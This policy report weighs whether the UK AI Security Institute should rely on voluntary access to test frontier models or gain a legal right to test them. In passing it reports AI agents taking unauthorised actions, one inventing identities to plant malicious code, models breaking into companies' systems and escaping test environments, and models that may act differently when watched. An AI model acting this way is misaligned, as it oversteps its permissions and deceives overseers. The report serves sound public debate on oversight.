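# Trusted partner or regulator: how the UK government should get access to test frontier AI models

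## What the AI Security Institute does and how it gets models to test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies that train these models, called developers in this report, include OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, and Google, which trains them through its London-based subsidiary Google DeepMind.

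Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. At that stage, outsiders can use the model only if the developer lets them, and no British law obliges it to give the government access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models", and giving it one would take legislation. The institute has only voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may lawfully refuse or end.

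People have long disagreed about whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) is weaker for relying on voluntary access to models. Some think it learns more by cooperating with developers than it would by compelling them. Others think access has to rest on law, because a company can withdraw voluntary access, narrow it, or time it to suit a product launch. The argument became less theoretical in autumn 2026, when AISI lost access to new models for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold them back.

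### Origins, money and staff

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023, the same month he hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The institute built on an earlier unit called the Frontier AI Taskforce and at first belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its mission, according to DSIT's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

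DSIT gave several reasons for the government to test models even though developers already test their own. Developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is only as good as the tester's knowledge of how people build weapons, and states keep much of that knowledge to themselves. The institute can therefore offer developers tests they would struggle to get elsewhere.

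The institute began with three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival firms can tell each other, and in 2023 developers also had no clear way to share information with the government. DSIT thought from the start that the institute could serve as a "trusted intermediary", with information shared "on a voluntary basis".

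The AI Security Institute had grown substantially by the summer of 2026. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff. Many of its senior people came from the industry. In mid-2026 the institute listed as its chief technology officer Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, count its recruitment of such people on less than private-sector pay among its main achievements. Staff who have worked for the developers are plainly useful to a body that relies on persuasion. If the institute became a regulator, their backgrounds would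 probably raise questions about its closeness to the firms it oversaw.

AISI's budget is modest by industry standards but has recently gone up. In its research budgets to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, or £240 million in total for those four years. DSIT said in a footnote that this would "maintain current operations", though it was a cut of about 9% in cash terms. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, equal to half of the four-year total, for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards.

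The same package created a separate AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats using AI. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to the HM Treasury announcement. The government now relies on the two companies' goodwill for these credits as well as for access to test their models.

### Which department it belongs to

Official pages disagree about which department AISI belongs to. On 22 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a fact sheet issued the same day, shows that responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. But in late 2026 the institute's home page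 still described it as a directorate of DSIT. So did the footer of the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 30 November.

The website is out of date. The fact sheet is explicit, and a later announcement is consistent with it. In September the Cabinet Office, the institute's new parent department, announced that Leung had become vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

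The move also reflects AISI's legal position as a directorate, which is an internal division of a ministry. No Act of Parliament establishes AISI or lists its functions, so a Prime Minister can move it, merge it or give it different work as part of a Whitehall reshuffle. An institute whose existence and functions were set out in an Act would be harder to rearrange. It would not necessarily have more power over developers, though, and this distinction matters in the history of the government's promises.

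### One test, from offer to release

A pre-deployment test starts when the developer, under its agreement with the institute, gives AISI's staff access to a model that it has not yet released. The founding document groups the staff's work on the model under four headings, which involve quite different tests.

Testers look first for what DSIT called dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate users and criminals. They check whether the model could help someone break into computer systems, work with dangerous biology or chemistry, run a large disinformation campaign, or acquire a weapon. The useful measure is how far the model lowers the barriers for a human attacker. Reciting textbook facts lowers them very little, but correcting a novice's mistakes might lower them a lot. The institute brings in specialists from inside and outside government to design these tests.

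Safeguard testing is a separate category, in which testers try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop people misusing a model. DSIT envisaged methods ranging from automated and hand-devised attacks on the complete system to "more intensive examinations of individual safeguard components". Attacks on the complete system need little more than an ordinary customer's access. To examine individual components, testers presumably need access to parts of the system that customers never see, so the depth of the test depends on how much access the developer is willing to give.

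The two sets of results need to be read together. A model with a dangerous ability might still be reasonable to release if its safeguards withstand serious attack, and weak safeguards matter much less if a model cannot do anything very dangerous.

Testers also look for signs that people could lose control of a system. In 2023, ministers worried that a system could deceive its human operators, copy itself without help, adapt to people's attempts to intervene, and help build more powerful AI. The remaining heading, effects on society, includes bias, manipulation, privacy and harm to democratic institutions. Much of that work can only be done once people are using the model, because it relies on usage data and incident reports.

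The testers then report their findings. The founding document lets the institute decide what to share with companies, ministers, regulators, other governments and the public. For the developer, the most useful part is a list of weaknesses it can still fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Fixing them is the company's task, because it has the technical means to do so and the institute does not.

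The developer then decides whether to release the model, when, and with what changes. DSIT says the institute "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and its tests are not meant to certify any system as safe. This partly reflects the limits of the science. In the same document, DSIT concedes that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do, and it uses the term evaluation-capability gap for cases where testers underestimate a system. If the tests find no dangerous ability, the model may lack one, or the testers may have had too little time or the wrong tools to bring it out.

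This procedure does not apply to models whose developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work, for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute has tested the hacking abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The Institute needs nobody's permission to test a model once its weights are public, so the argument about access is mostly about closed models, and about the weeks or days before any model is released.

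### What it cannot do

DSIT told Parliament in 2023 that the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and no Act gives it legal powers. AISI therefore cannot require a company to hand over a model, and it cannot delay a release, whatever it finds. Nor can it penalise a company that refuses access, grants it too late to be useful, or ignores what the testers report.

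No other body backs the institute with those powers either. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator and leaves AI to existing authorities in areas such as competition, human rights, and health and safety, as Paul Sandle of Reuters reported in August 2026.

The institute still has influence. Ministers wanted it to act as an early warning system, and a warning can affect what companies do even when no penalty is attached. A company that released a model after government testers had found a serious flaw would put its reputation at considerable risk, and perhaps invite legislation it would rather avoid. But the institute has this influence only over models that developers have let it test.

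### The voluntary agreements

Public descriptions of the agreements are fairly general. DSIT reported in July 2026 that the institute had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". According to Sandle, the agreements are voluntary, give the institute access before deployment, and are with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google "and others". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told him that they covered almost every frontier model developed by Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar.

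If Narayan is right, this is an impressive result for a body that cannot require developers to give it access. But "almost every" leaves some models out, and "Western" excludes the Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open models. His claim also reveals little about how thoroughly the institute can test each model. Pre-deployment access could mean two weeks with a finished model and its safeguards, or two days with an early version. Sandle's report has no figures for the length of access or for what testers may examine.

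Some cooperation takes the form of a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. Governments typically use these to record a commitment without creating legal duties, so the AI Security Institute would not normally be able to enforce one if a developer changed its mind. The institute has announced a new memorandum with Google DeepMind, which expands their joint research. Research partnerships of this kind are separate from access to unreleased models, although each probably makes the other easier.

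### The promise to legislate

Successive governments have said that firmer arrangements might follow. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, participants agreed that those who develop and deploy advanced AI share responsibility for keeping it safe. Developers would test their own systems, and governments would provide outside evaluations free of commercial pressure. The Sunak government presented its new institute as a source of evidence for later regulation but did not propose to make testing compulsory.

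Labour went further in 2024. Peter Kyle, who became science secretary when the party won power that July, said Labour would put the existing voluntary codes "on a statutory footing". He also promised to "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", a remark that PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quoted a year later. The second promise would plainly compel labs to release information, but that is less than requiring them to hand over an unreleased model for government staff to attack.

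The government began to back away from AI legislation almost as soon as Keir Starmer became Prime Minister on 5 July 2024. His ministers had an AI bill ready to announce in the King's Speech, the address in which the monarch reads out the government's programme, but they removed it at the last minute without giving reasons, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. In November, the science minister hinted that the government might not need the bill because developers might go on submitting models to the institute by agreement, according to MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*.

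In January 2025 the government published the fullest statement of its plans, a reply to a House of Commons committee that had examined the governance of AI. SCL's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), records two separate commitments. Ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. They also said they would put the institute on a statutory footing, "aimed at strengthening its voluntary collaboration role with AI developers".

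When Kyle spoke of a statutory footing in 2024, he meant the codes that developers followed. By January 2025 the phrase applied to the institute itself, and the stated purpose was to make cooperation work better. An Act of that kind could have made AISI permanent, defined its functions and protected it from reorganisations like the one in July 2026, without placing any obligation on OpenAI or Google. Any real compulsion would have had to come from the binding rules, whose contents were still to be settled. Labour promised binding rules for developers and a statute for the institute, but it never plainly said that the statute would let the institute demand a model. People who remember Labour promising to give the institute legal power over developers are combining these two promises.

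Neither promise produced a law. In January 2025 the government had accepted that legislation was necessary, but by August 2026 it treated legislation as one option, for use if the voluntary system stopped being enough. That month, Anthropic had just disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI reported that one of its agents had gone rogue. When Sandle asked Narayan about regulation, the minister answered that if it came to look like a way of protecting the public, "of course, we will look at it". He said he preferred to concentrate on outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism".

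Burnham has since sounded more worried than his minister did, but has not committed to a bill. On 30 November 2026 he read a committee of MPs two passages from the letter the institute's directors had sent him. The directors warned that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed how uncertain they were. Burnham then offered four principles for an international discussion: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. The transcript is in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

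Burnham said that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and that they might be "embedded within the AI labs". Testers inside a company would very likely see more than AISI's staff, who now receive a model shortly before launch. But he did not say what would happen if a company refused to have them. The next day, Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws", and the government had still not confirmed that any new law would follow.

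## The case for testing by cooperation

Ministers are the main advocates of the partnership case, the view that the institute learns more through cooperation than it would through compulsion. They have had to defend it more often as calls for a law have grown. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the institute's lack of statutory powers to get models among the gaps in British policy (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

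The argument for cooperation is that developers who give access get expert tests and a list of weaknesses to fix in return, so they have a reason to help make the tests good. The institute itself grew out of friendly talks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of development had surprised even them.

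### What ministers say

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the fullest case for cooperation on 8 July 2026, in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard had asked him whether it was satisfactory that the institute could not force companies to hand over models. Narayan said a law mattered less to him than making Britain about the best place in the world to check models before release. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States was getting models before deployment because a statute required it. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage, and that it had this access "as a result of capability, not statute". He argued that anyone who wanted to switch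 to another mechanism had to show that it would do better.

These facts support a weaker conclusion than the one Narayan drew. The lack of statutory access elsewhere would count against compulsion only if some country had required access by law and developers had refused, and he gave no example. The comparison with other countries is better evidence that skill matters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar bodies, yet by Narayan's account only the American government gets the same access as Britain. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) pointed out that Britain's institute was also the first of its kind and the best funded, and either advantage might explain its access as well as skill does.

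Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous". He meant this as a reason to leave a working arrangement alone, though supporters of a law could also cite it. He did not dismiss legislation, saying a statutory footing "at some point might be a helpful improvement".

Narayan had made much the same argument in February, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti said to him that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than like a medicine. He said that existing law punishes harm after release, and that the institute works with developers to reduce risks beforehand. He had seen no reason to think that a different institutional design would improve the institute's access, but said he would keep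 the question under review.

In May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's work before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that some of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). On this view, the purpose of testing is to inform people about risks, and punishment is left to other laws.

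In his interview with Sandle on 3 August, he still defended voluntary access as a way to see into frontier development, again without ruling out regulation. That same week, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the institute had seen AI agents take 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs in late July. One agent invented online identities in a failed attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. People who wanted a law saw such incidents as a reason to pass one, but a defender of cooperation could fairly reply that the institute had caught this behaviour without one.

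Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further than Narayan on 6 December, telling the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that testing should not become a legal duty. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one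 country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports him arguing that a country whose rules apply to no companies is no better off than one that attracts every company but regulates none of them.

The government would prefer to agree safeguards with other countries. It plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to promote a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and Business Quarter notes that Burnham has kept open the option of acting at home before those talks finish.

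### Depth

The deepest access would let testers examine a model's safeguards, reasoning, internal workings and training records, as well as use it as a customer would.

A law that compels access has to specify what the company must hand over, and its drafters can list only what they know about. A company that supplies everything on the list has done its duty, and its lawyers have good reason to read the list narrowly. When a company cooperates, testers can explain what they are trying to find out, and its engineers, who know the system far better, can suggest what would help. They might offer an internal tool, or a version of the model with one filter switched off, which the drafters of a law might not have known about.

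In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with voluntarily giving the deep access its evaluations needed, "including non-public tooling and safeguard details". A legal duty to provide the same access would be hard to draft. As eWeek observes, the drafters would have to decide whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent equipped with tools, passwords and a network connection.

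Developers may also worry about setting a precedent. The Tony Blair Institute warned that if Britain sought too much access, other countries might ask for the same in ways that put companies' intellectual property at risk. A developer might therefore give British testers access under a private agreement but oppose a statute requiring the same access, because other governments could copy the statute.

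A law would not necessarily limit testers to shallow access. Parliament could require companies to provide whatever the testers reasonably need, and companies could still volunteer more. The argument works only if companies give no more than the law requires. Some lawyers would surely advise that, but engineers who want their own model tested well might not follow the advice.

### Early access

Any legal duty to cooperate with testers would apply to a developer only once its model reached a trigger, such as release in Britain or a set amount of computation used in training. The Tony Blair Institute listed several triggers in 2024: 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU's AI Act, 10²⁶ in an American executive order of the time, and a training cost of $100 million in a Californian bill. It thought all of them imperfect and wanted a mixture that officials could update.

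Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can share a half-trained model or the first draft of a safeguard whenever both sides expect to learn something, without waiting for a particular event to trigger testing. Flaws are presumably easier to fix before the company has set a launch date or promised the product to customers.

Developers also have a reason to hide unfinished work from a regulator. An unfinished model may do alarming things that its developers intend to correct. They can fairly safely show it to testers who cannot penalise them. If those testers could fine them or delay the launch, prudent developers would wait and submit the finished version.

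Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain gets "a first look at the models well before deployment". But a developer that chooses when to share a model can also share it late, and a launch date gives it a reason to. Parliament could also require early access, triggered by an event such as the start of a large training run. The case for partnership therefore depends on developers choosing to share models early, and a record of when models arrived would show whether they do.

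### Candour

Candour is a developer's willingness to tell testers about problems they did not ask about and might not find. Testers have a few weeks at most with a model that the developer's staff have worked on for months, so a good hint can help them more than many hours of testing.

Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves oddly when it seems to detect that it is being watched, but is not sure the effect is real. Mentioning it to someone at the institute carries little risk today, because the institute cannot penalise the company. If the institute were a regulator, the remark could become evidence. The company would probably route conversations through its lawyers, and staff would learn to answer only the questions they were asked. A law can require companies to hand over documents and report known dangers, but it could not easily make the engineer share a hunch, because nobody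 could prove that the engineer had one. Of the five claimed gains, this informal sharing would be the hardest to reproduce through a well-drafted statute.

The Tony Blair Institute made a version of this argument in a paper. It said the government's AI testing institute should never become a regulator, "as this trusted position would be undermined". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, although an editor's note said that contributors did not endorse every point.

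Yet the paper supports only half of the case for partnership. It proposes that Parliament establish the institute in law as an independent technical body and require large developers to manage risks and report on them. It notes that companies in other industries often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. The institute would monitor compliance and report on it publicly, and other bodies would enforce the rules. Until a suitable regulator existed, ministers might impose penalties themselves, using evidence from the institute.

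That last proposal would damage the trust the paper was meant to protect. An engineer deciding whether to mention a flaw cares much more about whether a penalty could follow than about which office would impose it. To keep engineers willing to disclose flaws, the scheme would need protected use, a rule that what a company tells testers may not be used to punish it.

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute already speaks often to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help Ofcom apply its powers earlier in a system's life. He did not say that the institute passes on what developers tell it in confidence. But if developers are candid with the institute today, even though it talks to a regulator, this suggests that candour requires less separation from regulators than the argument implies.

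The government's public discretion about testing probably helps too. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for its Gemini 3 model. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That will reassure companies, but it also makes it hard for Parliament to check whether cooperation works as well as ministers say.

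### Speed

AI changes faster than legislation. The institute's staff can devise a new test this week and ask a developer to allow it next week. If the law prescribed the tests, ministers might have to consult and amend the rules first. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was heading.

This is a good reason to keep specific tests out of an Act, but a poor argument against having one. The Tony Blair Institute proposed leaving most technical details, including model access and the measures used in evaluations, out of primary legislation so that expert bodies could revise them. An Act could let the AI Security Institute test certain models by whatever methods it chose, leaving its staff as free to invent tests as they are now.

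A legal duty would still leave some delay, because a company can challenge a new demand in court and the testers may have to wait for the ruling while the launch date approaches. Under a voluntary agreement the company agrees or refuses, which is quicker, but a refusal leaves the testers without the access they asked for.

### Reach

Most frontier developers are outside Britain. Parliament can regulate what they sell to British customers, fine them or bar their products, but a company that dislikes the terms can leave the British market or launch there later than elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute urged the government to be realistic about its bargaining power, since restricting a model only in Britain would do little for safety. Criminals abroad could still use it to attack British targets, and British defenders would not have it. Reynolds made the same point about security, according to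 Business Quarter.

His warning about lost access, however, could mean either that British businesses and public bodies would be unable to use new models at all, or that the institute would be unable to test them before release. Constantin relays a report in *The Guardian* that officials fear the second, with the institute losing its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. A developer that left the British market would give up paying customers, whereas one that turned away the institute's testers would lose only some goodwill and the benefit of the tests, as long as access remained voluntary. If a law made testing a condition of sale, a company could no longer refuse the testers and keep the customers. Reynolds's argument therefore depends on companies being willing to give up those customers, or at least to make them wait.

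The developers are also not all equally distant from Britain. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are not in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". In February he had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that many of the teams behind Google's Gemini models work at DeepMind in King's Cross, London. British law can reach people and offices there, so the argument is weaker for Google than for Anthropic and OpenAI.

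Chinese developers of open models are even harder to reach, and Narayan told MPs that Britain has no statutory power over them. By late September he was saying that testing was not enough and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Open models limit what any testing can achieve, whether voluntary or compulsory. But the institute can test them without permission, so they provide little evidence about which approach is better for closed models.

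Britain's weak position also supports both sides of the argument. Academics briefed Parliament in July that the country could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). If so, provoking the developers is risky. But access could also disappear for reasons unrelated to British law, so choosing not to legislate would not secure it.

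### The strong claim and the weak claim

Defenders of cooperation argue that compulsion would give the institute less access than it has now, or make the weaker claim that cooperation is good enough for now. The two are easy to confuse. Reynolds comes close to the stronger claim, though he warned only that access could shrink. Narayan mostly makes the weaker one.

Both men oppose a testing law today, but their arguments would lead to different conclusions if the voluntary system failed. Narayan makes only the weak claim, which would then leave him a reason to legislate, so he can consistently say he would look at regulation if circumstances changed. Reynolds's strong claim implies that a law would make poor access worse, so his argument against legislating would still apply.

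If the weak claim is true, the institute should get nearly every closed frontier model before release under Britain's present system, with enough time and depth of access to find serious problems, and developers should fix what it finds. Access should also continue despite a rushed launch, a quarrel with a company or pressure from a foreign government. Repeated gaps would be strong evidence against the claim. Success would support it, but would be almost no evidence of what would happen under a law. Ministers tend not to address this when they cite the institute's record as a reason not to legislate.

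Testing the strong claim requires looking at places and industries where the law compels disclosure. If the claim is right, companies there will hand over little beyond what the rules list. Their staff will tell inspectors less than they would tell a body with no power to punish, and firms will delay products or withhold them from countries that impose the duty. If companies under compulsion keep volunteering information and selling their products, the claim is wrong, or at least needs narrowing to particular kinds of law.

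Britain has already run a weak version of this test. As late as 31 March 2025, the government, asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, said it was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The prospect of a law did not end cooperation. In October that year, asked about making tests compulsory, Narayan said the institute was evaluating models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to the same source. This is only weak evidence against the strong claim, because a promised bill with no published text binds nobody. Developers may even have cooperated partly to show that the bill was unnecessary, in which case the threat of legislation created some of the goodwill that ministers want to protect from it.

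## The case for a legal right to test

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued against relying on goodwill. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition criticism.

The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable", said that voluntary cooperation and access to talent had made it possible, and wanted the government to protect both. But they complained that cooperation does not guarantee that testers get new models before release or that companies disclose incidents. And when public testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing obliges the company to act.

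A month earlier, on 13 October, the committee had heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to that evidence and described how they work with AISI, and AISI and senior officials appeared last, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

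The government's lack of power to obtain models is one of ten gaps the MPs list, and a law that filled only that gap would leave most of the others open. Companies would still have no duty to report incidents or to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, and the government still could not halt a release. The MPs therefore want an access power to be part of a wider set of measures, including a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

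They also made the constitutional argument that a government answerable to Parliament must have the final say on which risks society should accept. It would apply even if every developer cooperated fully, because the companies would still be making those decisions. Ministers who reply that the institute already gets excellent access do not address this argument.

### Who wants a law and who wants a norm

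The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches data and AI, has called for legal powers of access since at least May 2024. Its *Safety first?* (2024) proposed that companies be required to hand over models, training data and documents as a condition of operating in Britain. The documents would cover matters far from security, such as a model's energy and water use and the labour practices behind it. By July 2026 the institute was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

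ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, would go much further. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making AISI itself the regulator. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Large data centres would need a second kind of licence, and businesses building on licensed models would need a third. A board could order a model's shutdown. ControlAI cites the government's promise of a statutory footing in support, but the government did not mention powers like these when it made that promise.

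The group also wants to prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence at general tasks. The law firm Pinsent Masons has reported on an attempt in Parliament to ban the development of such systems in Britain, which one supporter called "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". A right to test would be a small but necessary part of a programme like this. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines dangerous systems by what they can do, such as breaking into computer networks or acquiring money independently, so somebody would have to test a model to learn whether it met the definition.

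Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a law for different reasons. In September 2026 it called for an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The committee objects that developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. Parliament could fix that without giving anyone the right to test an unreleased model.

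Public support for legislation is equally broad and unspecific. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie, a Labour supporter who writes about AI policy, cites 2026 polling in which 85% of people thought Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe. Ritchie proposes enforcing the promises that most frontier developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to manage risks, including by testing models before deployment, and to be open with government about how they did it. Enforcing those promises would make companies test their models, but it would not necessarily give government testers access to them.

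Metreweli, the MI6 chief, seems to have asked only for a norm of independent testing. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she addressed her request at the Doha Forum to developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai. Business Quarter reports that she wanted independent testing to become an established requirement of AI development, which could mean a legal rule or an industry custom. Both industries she compared AI to have legal rules, but the article does not record her asking for one. A norm could at least extend to Shanghai, where an Act of Parliament would have little force.

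Some people who agree that access is fragile do not conclude that Britain needs a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that developers' goodwill is "no longer certain" and that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They advise making the institute less dependent on that access by helping to build a British industry of firms that check AI systems and by doing more research on international safety problems.

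### Access can end

An agreement that either side can leave lasts only while both gain from it. Developers now get a free and useful service from AISI. Ritchie argues that the agreement will get worse for them as models become more dangerous, because a warning from AISI could expose a company to claims of negligence.

Suppose testers tell a developer that its model could help a novice make a pathogen. If the company releases the model and someone uses it that way, victims could cite the warning in court. The company would have had no such warning if it had never shared the model with testers. Findings like this become more likely as models improve, so companies have more reason to refuse testing as their models become more dangerous. A voluntary system could therefore build up a long record of success on fairly low-risk models, then fail on the first one that could do enormous harm. This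 is why the number of models AISI has tested so far does little to reassure supporters of a law.

Liability could also encourage developers to accept testing, since a company that turned down free tests by government experts might look careless to a judge. The argument that liability discourages them is a plausible prediction about incentives, but Ritchie gives no example of a developer refusing access for fear of being sued.

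A legal right to test would make a company's refusal an offence or a breach with a penalty, whereas today a company can refuse by changing its policy. It would offer less protection against pressure from another government. If the right had existed in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold back models, they would have had to choose between obeying British law and complying with the American request.

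### Access can shrink

A company can also keep its agreement with the institute but give the institute less access. It might submit its safer models and hold back the most worrying one, or submit every model but allow only shallow tests. Outsiders would probably not notice either change, because public descriptions of the agreements are so general.

The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2024 that testers usually sent prompts to a model through an API, the connection that lets outside software use it, and could not examine the training data. This shallow access shows how a model responds to the questions a tester thinks of asking, but knowing what the model learned from can suggest better questions. If the data included detailed laboratory protocols, for instance, a tester would know to look for practical biological skills that had not shown up in ordinary use.

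The same article warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. A routine update after the tests would be enough to cause this, even if nobody intended to deceive. Even small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. A statute could make companies submit the version they plan to sell and resubmit it after any significant change. Its drafters would have to define which changes were significant, which would be difficult for products that developers update all the time.

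Some recent tests have gone well beyond ordinary use. According to eWeek, in the July 2026 runs in which agents took unauthorised actions, AISI allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers (filters for hacking activity) to measure the most the models could do. Testers would presumably need a developer's help or permission to disable them. Ministers can fairly cite this as a success for cooperation, but a supporter of a law would answer that the developer could refuse next time.

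Agreements about testing before release may also miss models that a company never releases. Such a model could spend months writing code and running experiments inside the company that trained it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts weak controls on this internal use among its ten gaps, and the incidents it mentions include agents breaking out of test environments. A legal right to test would miss these models too if it began only when a company planned a product launch. To cover internal use, the right would have to start earlier, perhaps when training reached a certain scale.

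### Findings can come too late

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer chooses when testers get a model and when customers do, so it controls how long the tests can last. If AISI receives a model ten days before launch and needs eight days to find a reliable way past its filters, the company's engineers have two days to fix the problem. If they cannot, the company has to either postpone the launch or release the model with a known flaw, in which case even good testing will have changed very little.

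Competition can produce this result even when a company wants thorough tests. A developer that allows six weeks for testing while its rivals allow one gives them a five-week head start. No developer can solve this alone, but a law could set the same minimum testing period for all of them. I expect some developers would welcome that, at least in private.

The rule would have to bind the rivals too, and if it covered only British releases, companies could still launch elsewhere first.

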